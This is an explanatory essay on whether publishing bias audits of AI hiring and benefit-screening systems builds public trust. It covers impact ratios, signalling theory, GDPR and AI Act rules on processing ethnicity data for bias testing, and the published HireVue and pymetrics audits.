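# Do published bias audits build trust in organisations and their AI systems?

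## What a bias audit shows and how publishing it could affect trust

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outputs disadvantage people of a particular sex, ethnicity or other group. Employers run these audits on software that ranks job applicants, and public authorities run them on software that picks out benefit claims for closer checks. Some of these organisations then publish the full figures, a summary, or only the fact that they ran a test.

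Publishing a bias audit might expose discrimination and lead someone to correct it. It might also make people more willing to rely on the organisation and its software just because they know someone checked for bias. The legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius call this effect on trust the symbolic function of testing. The effect matters for the law because a test for ethnic bias usually needs data on people's ethnicity. If visible testing builds trust, that seems like a reason to let organisations collect the data.

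### Comparing outcomes between groups

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says an audit compares how a product behaves with what somebody has clearly said it should do. In a bias audit, the system is expected not to favour one group over another, and the simplest check is to count the outcomes for each group.

In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to decide which applicants get an interview. The system selects 80 of 400 applicants in group A and 45 of 300 in group B, so the selection rates are 20% and 15%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which gives 1.00 for group A and 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 for group B. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires this calculation for hiring software and publication of the results. For tools that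 score people instead of selecting them, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge whether a ratio such as 0.75 is bad. It comes from the 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. In the EEOC (2024) text of the guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above 80% generally does not.

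So the invented company narrowly fails. If the system had picked three more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. Even if the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 9% of the time in samples of this size. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count against a company if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 may still count against it if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

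The ratio also describes an outcome without explaining its cause. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a test that has an adverse impact by validating it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance. Conversely, a system that chose interviewees by lottery would tend towards a ratio of 1.00 but would be useless for identifying good candidates.

The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims over unequal outcomes. The National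 Law Review also reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate an impact ratio without treating 0.80 as a pass mark.

An auditor usually cannot measure bias without knowing who belongs to which group, although there are exceptions, such as feeding a system pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. A test that ignores groups can miss very large differences. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose regular tests of face recognition software did not measure demographic differences before 2019. For years it overlooked that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

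An organisation can ask people for their group, or it can estimate the group from names, addresses or photographs. Asking leaves gaps. The calculation in the New York department's worked example omits 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Estimating introduces errors, and random errors tend to make a system look fairer than it is because they mix the groups together. If the invented company's auditor misclassified a random 15% of the people in each of groups A and B, the measured ratio would average about 0.82, high enough for the same system to pass.

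Dividing applicants into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. In the same New York example, every sex and every ethnic category has a ratio comfortably above 0.80 when taken alone, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a category this small out of the ratios if the published summary justifies the omission and still gives the category's numbers.

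A bias audit can produce a precise number that needs a lot of interpretation, and most of the people whose trust is at stake will never interpret it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Here, trust means a person's willingness to rely on an organisation or system despite the risk that it will let them down. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. The two can differ. People may rely on a biased system because it comes with a reassuring notice, or avoid a fair one because an earlier system treated them badly.

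In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as accepting vulnerability to others. They point out that people do not all risk the same thing when they trust. Someone with savings and other job offers has less to lose if a hiring tool turns out to be unfair, while someone without them may reasonably demand more evidence before trusting it. Knowles and colleagues therefore doubt that trustworthiness is purely an objective property of a system, which people perceive well or badly. One person's distrust of a system may be as justified as another's trust in it. For example, the invented company's software gives a member of group A less to worry about than a member of group B.

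An applicant may trust an employer but not its screening software, or the reverse. A bias audit examines one system, on one set of data, for one kind of fault. Any wider trust based on it is an inference, and sometimes a poor one. Raji and colleagues cite the face recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" while it faced legal action over how it had obtained its face data. Even if the accuracy claim were true, it would not be a reason to trust the company with photographs.

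A published audit bears even less directly on trust in AI generally. Knowles and colleagues treat statements such as "I don't trust AI" as judgements that come from personal experience and from what has happened to the groups a person belongs to. One employer's audit seems unlikely to change such a judgement much. A study that asks people about "AI" and one that asks about a particular company may therefore get different answers without contradicting each other.

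### Audits as signals

An applicant sees one decision, which reveals almost nothing about whether a system selects 20% of one group and 15% of another. The company can find out. Economists call this an information asymmetry. They use the term "signal" for a visible act from which others infer a quality they cannot observe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats an AI organisation's agreement to let others audit it as a signal, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) applies the same idea to certificates on AI systems.

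The standard model of signalling, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), concerns employers who cannot tell before hiring how productive a worker will be. One question is why an employer should believe a signal that a less productive worker could also send. In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not make either group more productive, but a given amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y*, in money and effort, and the others only *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education produces 2, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1.

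Reaching *y\** is thus worth 1 to any worker. If *y\** is 1.5, studying would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't do it. It costs the more productive workers only 0.75, so they do. This confirms the employer's belief, and the diploma distinguishes the two groups. The same happens for any *y\** between 1 and 2. Everybody studies if *y\** is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2, so in both cases the employer learns nothing from workers' education.

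Now replace the workers with two firms, one fair and one biased, and the diploma with a published audit. Write *V* for what the public's trust is worth to a firm, and *C* for what the audit costs it. The audit separates the firms only if

$$C_{\text{fair}} < V < C_{\text{biased}}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that trust is worth €100,000 to each firm and that the audit costs the fair firm €40,000. If the audit would cost the biased firm €130,000, only the fair firm goes ahead, and the public can read the audit as proof of fairness. If it would cost the biased firm €60,000, both go ahead and the public can't tell which firm is fair. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) derives a recent version of this condition for AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. It finds that honest and dishonest agents can be told apart exactly when a dishonest agent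 would lose more by keeping up a false claim than it would gain.

The theory therefore depends on an audit being a greater burden for a biased firm than for an unbiased one. The auditor's fee will be much the same for both, so the extra burden has to come from what the audit may reveal. A biased firm may have to publish embarrassing figures, repair its system first, or live with the risk that a journalist or a court later finds what the audit missed. A bare statement that "we have audited our system for bias" carries hardly any of these burdens, so on this theory it should persuade a careful reader much less than published results do.

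Any control a firm has over the results makes the signal easier for a biased firm to send too. In a self-audit, the firm tests its own system. In a third-party audit, an outsider does the testing, but the firm may still choose and pay the outsider and decide what to release. Raji and colleagues warn about all of these arrangements. They point to corporate sustainability certificates, where vague standards have created a danger of "cheap talk", or claims anyone can make regardless of their conduct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* adds a difficulty specific to AI, whose tasks are complex enough to make an organisation's credibility hard to judge at all.

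### How far an announcement should move belief

Real firms will not sort themselves perfectly. Some fair ones never bother with an audit, and some biased ones announce one anyway. Bayes' rule shows how much an announcement is then worth. It gives the probability that a firm is fair, once it has announced an audit, as

$$P(\text{fair} \mid \text{announces}) = \frac{P(\text{fair}) \, P(\text{announces} \mid \text{fair})}{P(\text{fair}) \, P(\text{announces} \mid \text{fair}) + P(\text{biased}) \, P(\text{announces} \mid \text{biased})}$$

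Suppose a person initially thinks a firm is 50% likely to be fair, and then the firm announces an audit. If 90% of fair firms and 80% of biased firms announce audits, the person's estimate should rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If only 20% of biased firms do, it should rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The whole example, including these percentages, is made up. The table also shows what the person's estimate should be if the firm stays silent, and if every firm announces an audit, for example because a law requires it.

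| Fair firms that announce | Biased firms that announce | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | no firm is silent |

In the last row, the announcement provides no evidence about a firm, so only the content of the audits can distinguish one firm from another. The starting point also matters. A person who starts at 10%, perhaps with good reason, reaches only 33% after the same announcement that takes the first person to 82%.

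Bayes' rule gives the belief a person should hold if they know what share of biased firms announce audits, but hardly anyone knows this. Someone who assumes the share is 20% when it is really 80% will be 82% confident that a firm announcing an audit is unbiased. The evidence supports only 53%, so most of the increase in their trust is mistaken.

In Spence's model, the employer corrects such mistakes by watching new workers on the job. A rejected applicant gets no comparable feedback. They don't learn what happened to the other 699 people, so a false belief about what audits mean could survive for a long time. Reputation might partly make up for this, because a firm that publishes an audit every year has something to lose if someone shows that an audit was misleading. Spence left reputation out by assuming that people enter the market too seldom to build one.

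### Four questions about published audits

The claim that published audits build trust runs together several questions, and evidence on one of them may say little about the rest.

- **Do people notice the audit?** A signal that nobody receives cannot change anyone's mind. An experiment that puts the audit in front of its participants skips this question, and a summary deep in a company's website may fail it.
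- **Does the audit raise their trust?** This is a matter for measurement, and the answer may depend on whether people hear only that a test took place or also what it found. It may also differ between trust in the system, in the organisation and in AI.
- **Is that trust deserved?** A rise in trust is compatible with a biased system, as the 82% case shows. Answering this takes evidence about the system and the quality of the audit, which no survey of attitudes can supply.
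- **Could the gain in trust justify processing sensitive data?** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data on ethnicity, religion or health in principle. A gain in trust would have to be large enough to weigh against the risks of holding such data, and it would have to depend on holding them. If an organisation could earn the same trust by some other means, the argument for an exception would lose most of its force.

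## The argument that visible testing justifies processing sensitive data

The company in the earlier hiring example had 700 applicants, and its software picked 125 of them for interview. Suppose the company operates in the EU and wants to know whether the software disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnicity. It has every applicant's CV and a record of who got an interview, but it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity, and the GDPR in principle prohibits it from finding out.

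Lawmakers can make exceptions to this ban. According to the symbolic argument, one reason to do so is that visible testing might build trust, and another is that it might uncover discrimination.

### How Article 9 blocks a test for ethnic bias

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These are data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company can usually compare its treatment of men and women without processing special category data. It would need such data to compare ethnic or religious groups.

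Van Bekkum (2026), in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, reprints a 2023 article written with Zuiderveen Borgesius that analyses this situation. They point out that the word "revealing" also covers guesses, so the company may not infer ethnicity from names or photographs. The ban therefore covers both of the usual ways to learn who belongs to which group.

The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. A recruiter who doesn't know an applicant's religion can't reject them for it, which is why *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes Article 9 as a kind of preventive protection. This protection works less well against software. An applicant's postcode or school may correlate with ethnicity, and so may some combination of hundreds of details that nobody would suspect. Software that relies on such details can reject most applicants from one group without receiving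 a record of anyone's ethnicity.

Under EU law, a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The company is liable even if it didn't know about the disadvantage, which the GDPR makes very hard to measure.

### Why consent and the other exceptions rarely help

A person can lift the ban on processing their own sensitive data by giving explicit consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given. The last condition is hard to meet in hiring. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, thinks applicants and employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer. If someone agrees only because refusing might cost them the job, their consent is invalid.

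Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that an employer might ask rejected applicants after filling the job, when they have less to fear. But people can still refuse, and refusals can ruin the test. Suppose, with invented response rates, that all 125 interviewees answer the company's question. Among the people the software rejected, 60% of group A answer but only 40% of group B, who may be warier of the question. The company then has data on 272 people in group A, of whom it interviewed 80, and 147 in group B, of whom it interviewed 45. In this data, the selection rates are 29% for group A and 31% for group B, so group B appears slightly favoured, although the true rates are 20% and 15%.

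Article 9 contains other exceptions that look promising at first:

- **Employment and social security law.** This exception needs a specific authorisation in EU or national law or in a collective agreement. Dutch law, for example, lets employers process health data to help sick employees return to work. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no such law for testing AI systems when they wrote.
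- **Legal claims.** A company might say that it tests its software to avoid being sued. The exception covers actual or imminent claims, however, and a general fear of future ones isn't enough.
- **Substantial public interest, and research or statistics.** Both of these require a basis in EU or national law. They let lawmakers create an exception for bias testing but do not themselves give the company one.

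A company that meets the conditions of Article 9 still needs a legal ground under Article 6, as it does for any personal data. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* likewise concludes that recruiters should rarely meet the Article 9 conditions, and notes that this is a problem when someone needs sensitive data to detect discrimination.

Some scholars of equality law read the GDPR more generously. Makkonen, in the *European handbook on equality data* (2016), expected consent to become the most common basis for processing sensitive data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Farkas and Alidadi as suggesting that data protection law is no obstacle to fighting discrimination, but say they found no detailed argument for this view. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different situations in mind, since people can refuse to give data to an equality survey much more easily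 than to a prospective employer.

### From equality statistics to bias audits

The symbolic argument began as an argument for compiling equality statistics, which are figures on how different groups fare. Makkonen gave several practical reasons for compiling them, then added that the mere existence of a system for collecting the data "sends a message to actual and potential perpetrators, actual and potential victims" and to everyone else that society disapproves of discrimination and is willing to act against it. This message may prevent some discrimination. Alidadi (2017), in *Gauging progress towards equality?*, makes a similar argument for collecting equality data in general.

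Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius apply the idea to AI. They write that if the public knows an organisation checks its AI systems for discrimination, trust in its AI practices can increase, and potential victims can see that it takes the problem seriously. They mention this argument only "for completeness' sake" and do not find it particularly strong. They think no better of the opposite argument, that an organisation earns trust by not collecting sensitive data at all.

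Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum are inconsistent about how much prominence to give the trust argument. The conclusion of their earlier article lists trust as one of two main arguments for an exception. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, their later piece for privacy professionals, names the detection and correction of discrimination as the main argument and does not mention trust as an argument.

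They also don't always mean trust in the same thing. The body of the 2023 article refers to trust in an organisation's AI practices, while the conclusion refers to consumers' trust in an AI system. In a Dutch version, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) write that people might place more trust in the organisation "or AI".

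The bigger difference between Makkonen's argument and the one about audits is in how the message does good. In Makkonen's argument, society addresses people who might discriminate. If the message deters them, there is less discrimination, whether or not anybody's trust changes. In the argument about audits, an organisation tells people something about itself, and the benefit lies in what they then believe. Applicants may be glad to believe it, but their belief doesn't make the software treat them any better.

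A company that announces an audit is vouching for its own software, so it also has more to gain from being believed than a government that compiles labour market figures, which are mostly about other employers.

Some of the deterrence could remain inside a company. Developers who know that someone will compare results by ethnicity may think harder before using postcodes, and a manager may avoid buying a tool that would probably fail the test. But this effect depends on staff expecting a real test, and it would be just as strong if the public never heard about the testing.

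### Why the argument might be weak

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give no detailed reasons for their verdict and cite no experiments on trust. The case below reconstructs what could support that verdict and does not summarise what they wrote.

The supposed benefit comes from people knowing about a test, which need not use special category data. It could use paired invented applications, for example. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, reports that the organisation auditing risk profiling at the Dutch agency that pays student grants lacked sensitive data, so it tested for bias against groups outside the protected categories. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test can give a first impression, but maintains that finding bias against specific ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity.

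So the agency could show the public an audit without using the data that Article 9 protects. Building trust was therefore a reason to lift the ban only if an audit that used ethnicity data would have earned more trust. Only an experiment comparing the two kinds of audit could show whether it would.

Trust can also grow when the testing doesn't work. In the 2023 article, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that good practice in auditing is still in its infancy. They cite interviews in which practitioners reported that their data on which groups people belonged to might be inaccurate because someone else had collected them for another purpose. Many practitioners in an earlier study had no infrastructure for collecting accurate data. Methods have improved since then, but an applicant who reads that a company "tests its AI for bias" still can't tell whether the testing was careful.

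The symbolic argument has a problem whether or not the test works. A working test lets the company find and correct discrimination, which is already a better reason to process the data. If the test doesn't work, people who trust the company because of it are mistaken.

A small calculation shows how much room this leaves. Let *q* be the share of tests that work, in the sense that they lead an organisation to correct bias. Let *D* be the value of those corrections, *T* the value of the trust that goes with them, *M* the harm done by trust in tests that do not work, and *H* the harm and risk of processing the data. Processing is worthwhile on balance if

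$$q(D + T) - (1 - q)M > H$$

This example uses invented figures in arbitrary units, with *D* = 6 and *H* = 4. If trust counts for nothing, so that *T* and *M* are both zero, more than 67% of tests have to work for processing to be justified. If *T* and *M* are both 2, the threshold falls to 60%, so trust changes the answer only when between 60% and 67% of tests work. Below 50%, trust counts against processing, because more of it is misplaced than deserved.

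Giving trust more weight helps only a little. If *T* and *M* are both 6, so that deserved trust is worth as much as the corrections, the threshold is still 56%. The harm done by misplaced trust matters more. With *T* = 2 and *M* = 0, the threshold falls to 50%. The symbolic argument should therefore seem stronger to someone who thinks false reassurance is harmless than to someone who expects it to stop people from complaining or looking for discrimination.

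### What the gain in trust has to outweigh

Holding the data does some harm even when an organisation does everything right. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. People may also feel uneasy about a file on their religion or sexual orientation even if nobody opens it. The privacy scholar Ryan Calo calls this subjective harm, a perceived loss of control that causes fear or discomfort.

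Other harms depend on what happens to the data afterwards. An outsider may steal the data, or an employee may look at them without permission. The organisation may find new uses for them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a company that starts using data on sexual orientation for personalised marketing. The police may demand access. The extreme case is the occupied Netherlands, where the Nazis could easily find Jewish people because the population register recorded religion and ethnicity.

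An exception may also encourage organisations to collect more data than the testing needs. Balayn and Gürses, in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), warn that efforts to remove bias from AI could increase surveillance of the groups already vulnerable to it.

These drawbacks mainly affect the people the audit is supposed to reassure, while part of the benefit goes to the organisation through more applicants, more customers or less criticism. The GDPR clause that lawmakers can use to create an exception requires a *substantial public interest*, proportionality and safeguards for the people concerned. A better reputation for one company would be hard to present as a substantial public interest.

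### The best case for the argument

A defender can answer that reassurance helps applicants as well as the employer's image. Applicants from a group that employers have often mistreated can't see whether a particular employer's software is fair. If they assume that it isn't, some won't apply, and they lose a chance at a job even if the software would have treated them fairly. If the software is fair, a credible audit could earn their trust and lead them to apply, which correcting the software alone would not do.

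This answer also explains why ethnicity data might be necessary. An audit that compares only men and women does little to reassure someone who fears ethnic discrimination. Tests with invented names partly address that fear, but they show how the software reacts to a name rather than how real applicants from the group fare. For that person, a published comparison of real outcomes across ethnic groups may be the most convincing evidence.

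Publicity might also improve the testing. A company that has publicly promised an annual audit can't quietly drop it when the results are bad, and its staff, journalists or a works council can ask to see the figures. People may be more willing to provide their data if they believe it will be used in a real test, which would reduce the distortion caused by refusals.

These claims are plausible, and they make the symbolic function a respectable additional benefit of effective testing. But each benefit depends on a test that works and on results that outsiders can examine, so none of them supports giving an organisation ethnicity data merely so that it can be seen to test. The defence therefore does little to weaken van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's verdict, although it suggests that they could have said more for the argument. Their verdict is the judgement of two scholars and should not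 be taken as a consensus in the field.

### What Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed

The EU did create an exception in Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act, which allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, migration and law enforcement.

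The central condition was that the processing be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Van Bekkum explains this through the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which requires an organisation to choose the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim. The provider also had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

Article 10(5) did not allow employers to process ethnicity data in order to reassure applicants. An employer that really needed to look for ethnic bias could be eligible, even if it also hoped that the testing would win public trust.

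The symbolic argument seems to gain little support from Article 1 of the Act, which includes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims. Trustworthiness is different from trust, and such a general aim seems a weak basis for widening a narrowly worded exception.

The safeguards in Article 10(5) fit awkwardly with the idea of an audit as a signal. One forbids the organisation to transmit the data to other parties or give them access. Read literally, this could stop an independent auditor from examining the individual records, although an independent check would be more convincing than a self-audit. Secure multi-party computation, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention in the 2023 article, may be a way around this. It is a cryptographic method that would let an organisation and a statistics office run a test together without showing each other the model or the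 sensitive data, but they add that it is complicated to set up.

Another safeguard requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it may also prevent a journalist or court from repeating the test later. Signalling theory suggests that a published audit is believable partly because the organisation risks later exposure. The organisation must record why it needed the data, but Article 10(5) did not require it to publish the record or the results.

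### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

Article 10(5) left out many organisations that might want to test. It did not cover deployers, which use an AI system under their own authority without being its provider. If the invented company had rented its hiring software, it could not have relied on the exception. A Dutch dating app developer that wanted to check whether its software disadvantaged non-white users could not have relied on it either, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. Van Bekkum also read the exception as covering only bias in the datasets used to develop a system, which would exclude bias that arises when someone uses the system in a new setting.

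The European Commission proposed to widen the exception in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. In their January 2026 response, the EU's data protection bodies wanted processing to remain strictly necessary and its scope to be clearly defined, the National Law Review reports. Parliament adopted the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

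The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and put the exception into a new Article 4a of the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems can still use the exception, and now so can deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For these additional users, the text refers to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, without mentioning development datasets. That seems to let a deployer test the decisions a system makes in practice.

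So the company can now process ethnicity data to test software it rents, and the dating app can do the same to test its software. Both must still show that the processing is strictly necessary and follow all the old safeguards, including those on access and deletion. The article explicitly creates no duty for these additional users to test.

The new law is wider, but trust plays no greater part in its justification. In the preamble, lawmakers describe detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest because doing so protects people from its effects, including discrimination. Their example is software that scores applications for permits or licences and may keep certain groups from public services. They do not mention public confidence as a reason for processing sensitive data.

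According to the preamble, Article 4a should apply from the date the AI Act begins to apply, which is generally 2 August 2026. The duties of providers of high-risk hiring systems, including the duty to examine their data for bias, start on 2 December 2027. In December 2026, organisations are therefore allowed to process sensitive data for these tests, but most of the related duties have not yet started. Until they do, any testing under the AI Act is largely voluntary, so a wish to look trustworthy could well influence which organisations test.

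A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, not yet law, would change the GDPR itself. It includes an exception for special category data that end up in AI training datasets. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) distinguishes this from the deliberate use of such data to find bias under Article 4a. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page on the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

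### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has had a broader exception since 2018, when it was still a member of the EU. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no other member state that had adopted one, although the Dutch government had considered it. They found comparable exceptions outside the EU in Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa.

The British rule, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, is not specific to AI. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation if this is necessary to monitor whether different groups enjoy equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. Organisations may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, or process the data if this is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. People can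 opt out in writing.

| | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a | UK condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers and deployers of AI systems and models | Any organisation |
| Purpose | Detecting and correcting bias | Detecting and correcting bias | Monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment |
| Threshold | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Necessary |
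| Is public trust a stated ground? | No | No | No |

The British condition is closer to Makkonen's equality statistics, because monitoring is legitimate in its own right under it. An employer can ask every applicant about their ethnicity, year after year, without first suspecting that particular software is biased. It can therefore publish regular results more easily than an EU employer that has to delete the data once it has corrected a bias. But British lawmakers also made equality the purpose of the processing, so an employer that collected the data only to make a good impression would not meet the condition.

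## Published audits of hiring tools in the United States

Two American sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, published bias audits around 2021, before any law required them to. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Kevin Parker, who ran HireVue at the time of its audit, said the company wanted independent evaluations partly to build trust. In HR Brew's *Eliminating bias from automated recruiting is easier said than done* (2022), Parker and pymetrics's chief executive, Frida Polli, said they felt auditing had helped people trust their companies and the industry. Both had products to sell, and neither gave figures to support this impression.

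### HireVue's audit by ORCAA

HireVue sold software that scored recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil". Around the same time the privacy organisation EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

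HireVue then paid O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, to audit its software. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit took place in April and May 2020 and covered one use of the software, screening early-career candidates. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

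ORCAA mostly read documents and interviewed people. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It did not examine the code or run its own tests on HireVue's data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people.

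ORCAA's main finding was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It said the company already tested each model against the four-fifths rule and for statistical significance, and would not release a model that failed both tests.

The audit also found at least one problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA gave no figures on whether those candidates then did better or worse.

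ORCAA acknowledged that its work "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. The audit left out the custom assessments HireVue built for individual clients, such as those predicting sales. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statement that the company had made the promised changes.

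HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that called the same case "a representative use case". The release also quoted the main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". ORCAA's sentence was about the assessments it had examined, but the bracketed name, which HireVue added, makes it read like a verdict on HireVue's assessments in general.

Several news outlets accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, as saying that HireVue had turned thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field. HireVue replied that it had published the report and that the press release specified which assessment ORCAA had audited. Zuloaga added that the audited case overlapped substantially with the assessments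 most candidates take.

The reply is partly right, since the press release does mention early-career candidates. But it doesn't explain why HireVue called the case representative when its auditor had written that the case might not be. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* also objects that HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. This objection and HireVue's claim that the report was public could both be true if people had to accept conditions before downloading it, but such conditions would discourage the readers most likely to find the discrepancy.

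ORCAA thought HireVue deserved credit for volunteering for an audit, and that doing so and acting on the findings was evidence that the company cared about fairness. O'Neil told The Markup that companies' lawyers often worried about losing "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem they couldn't fix, and that this was the most common reason for not hiring ORCAA. If firms with something to hide avoid auditors, then hiring one is some evidence that a firm has less to hide. But HireVue was facing a federal complaint and bad press, so it had a strong motive to get an audit whether or not its software was fair.

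### The pymetrics audit by Northeastern University

Pymetrics asked applicants to play short online games and recommended those who played like an employer's successful staff. It claimed to test every model for bias before use. In the summer of 2020 it paid Northeastern University to have a team of computer scientists check this claim. The team described its work in a report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), and in a conference paper written with pymetrics staff, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues).

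Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish an employer's successful staff, typically 50 to 100 people, from a comparison group of earlier players. It then tested the model for bias by running it on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, with equal proportions from each protected group. The model had to pass the four-fifths rule. If it failed, pymetrics retrained it. If no version passed, pymetrics did not deploy one.

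The auditors got the source code, the files from seven completed client projects and the full data from one of them. They confirmed that the code carried out the test correctly and that the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. They also played the part of a malicious client and fed the system manipulated data about an employer's staff, but it never produced a biased model without detecting the bias.

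Nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model anyway, which the auditors identified as a weak point. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection. They concluded overall that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the audit's stated limits.

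The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not ask whether the games predicted job performance, and they made no claims about models pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

The team did more to protect its independence than ORCAA's report describes. It kept its tests secret from pymetrics and retained the right to publish bad results. The university received the full payment, as a grant, before pymetrics saw the findings. *Algorithm Audits*, a page on the lead auditor's website, links to the contract and the budget. However, pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly.

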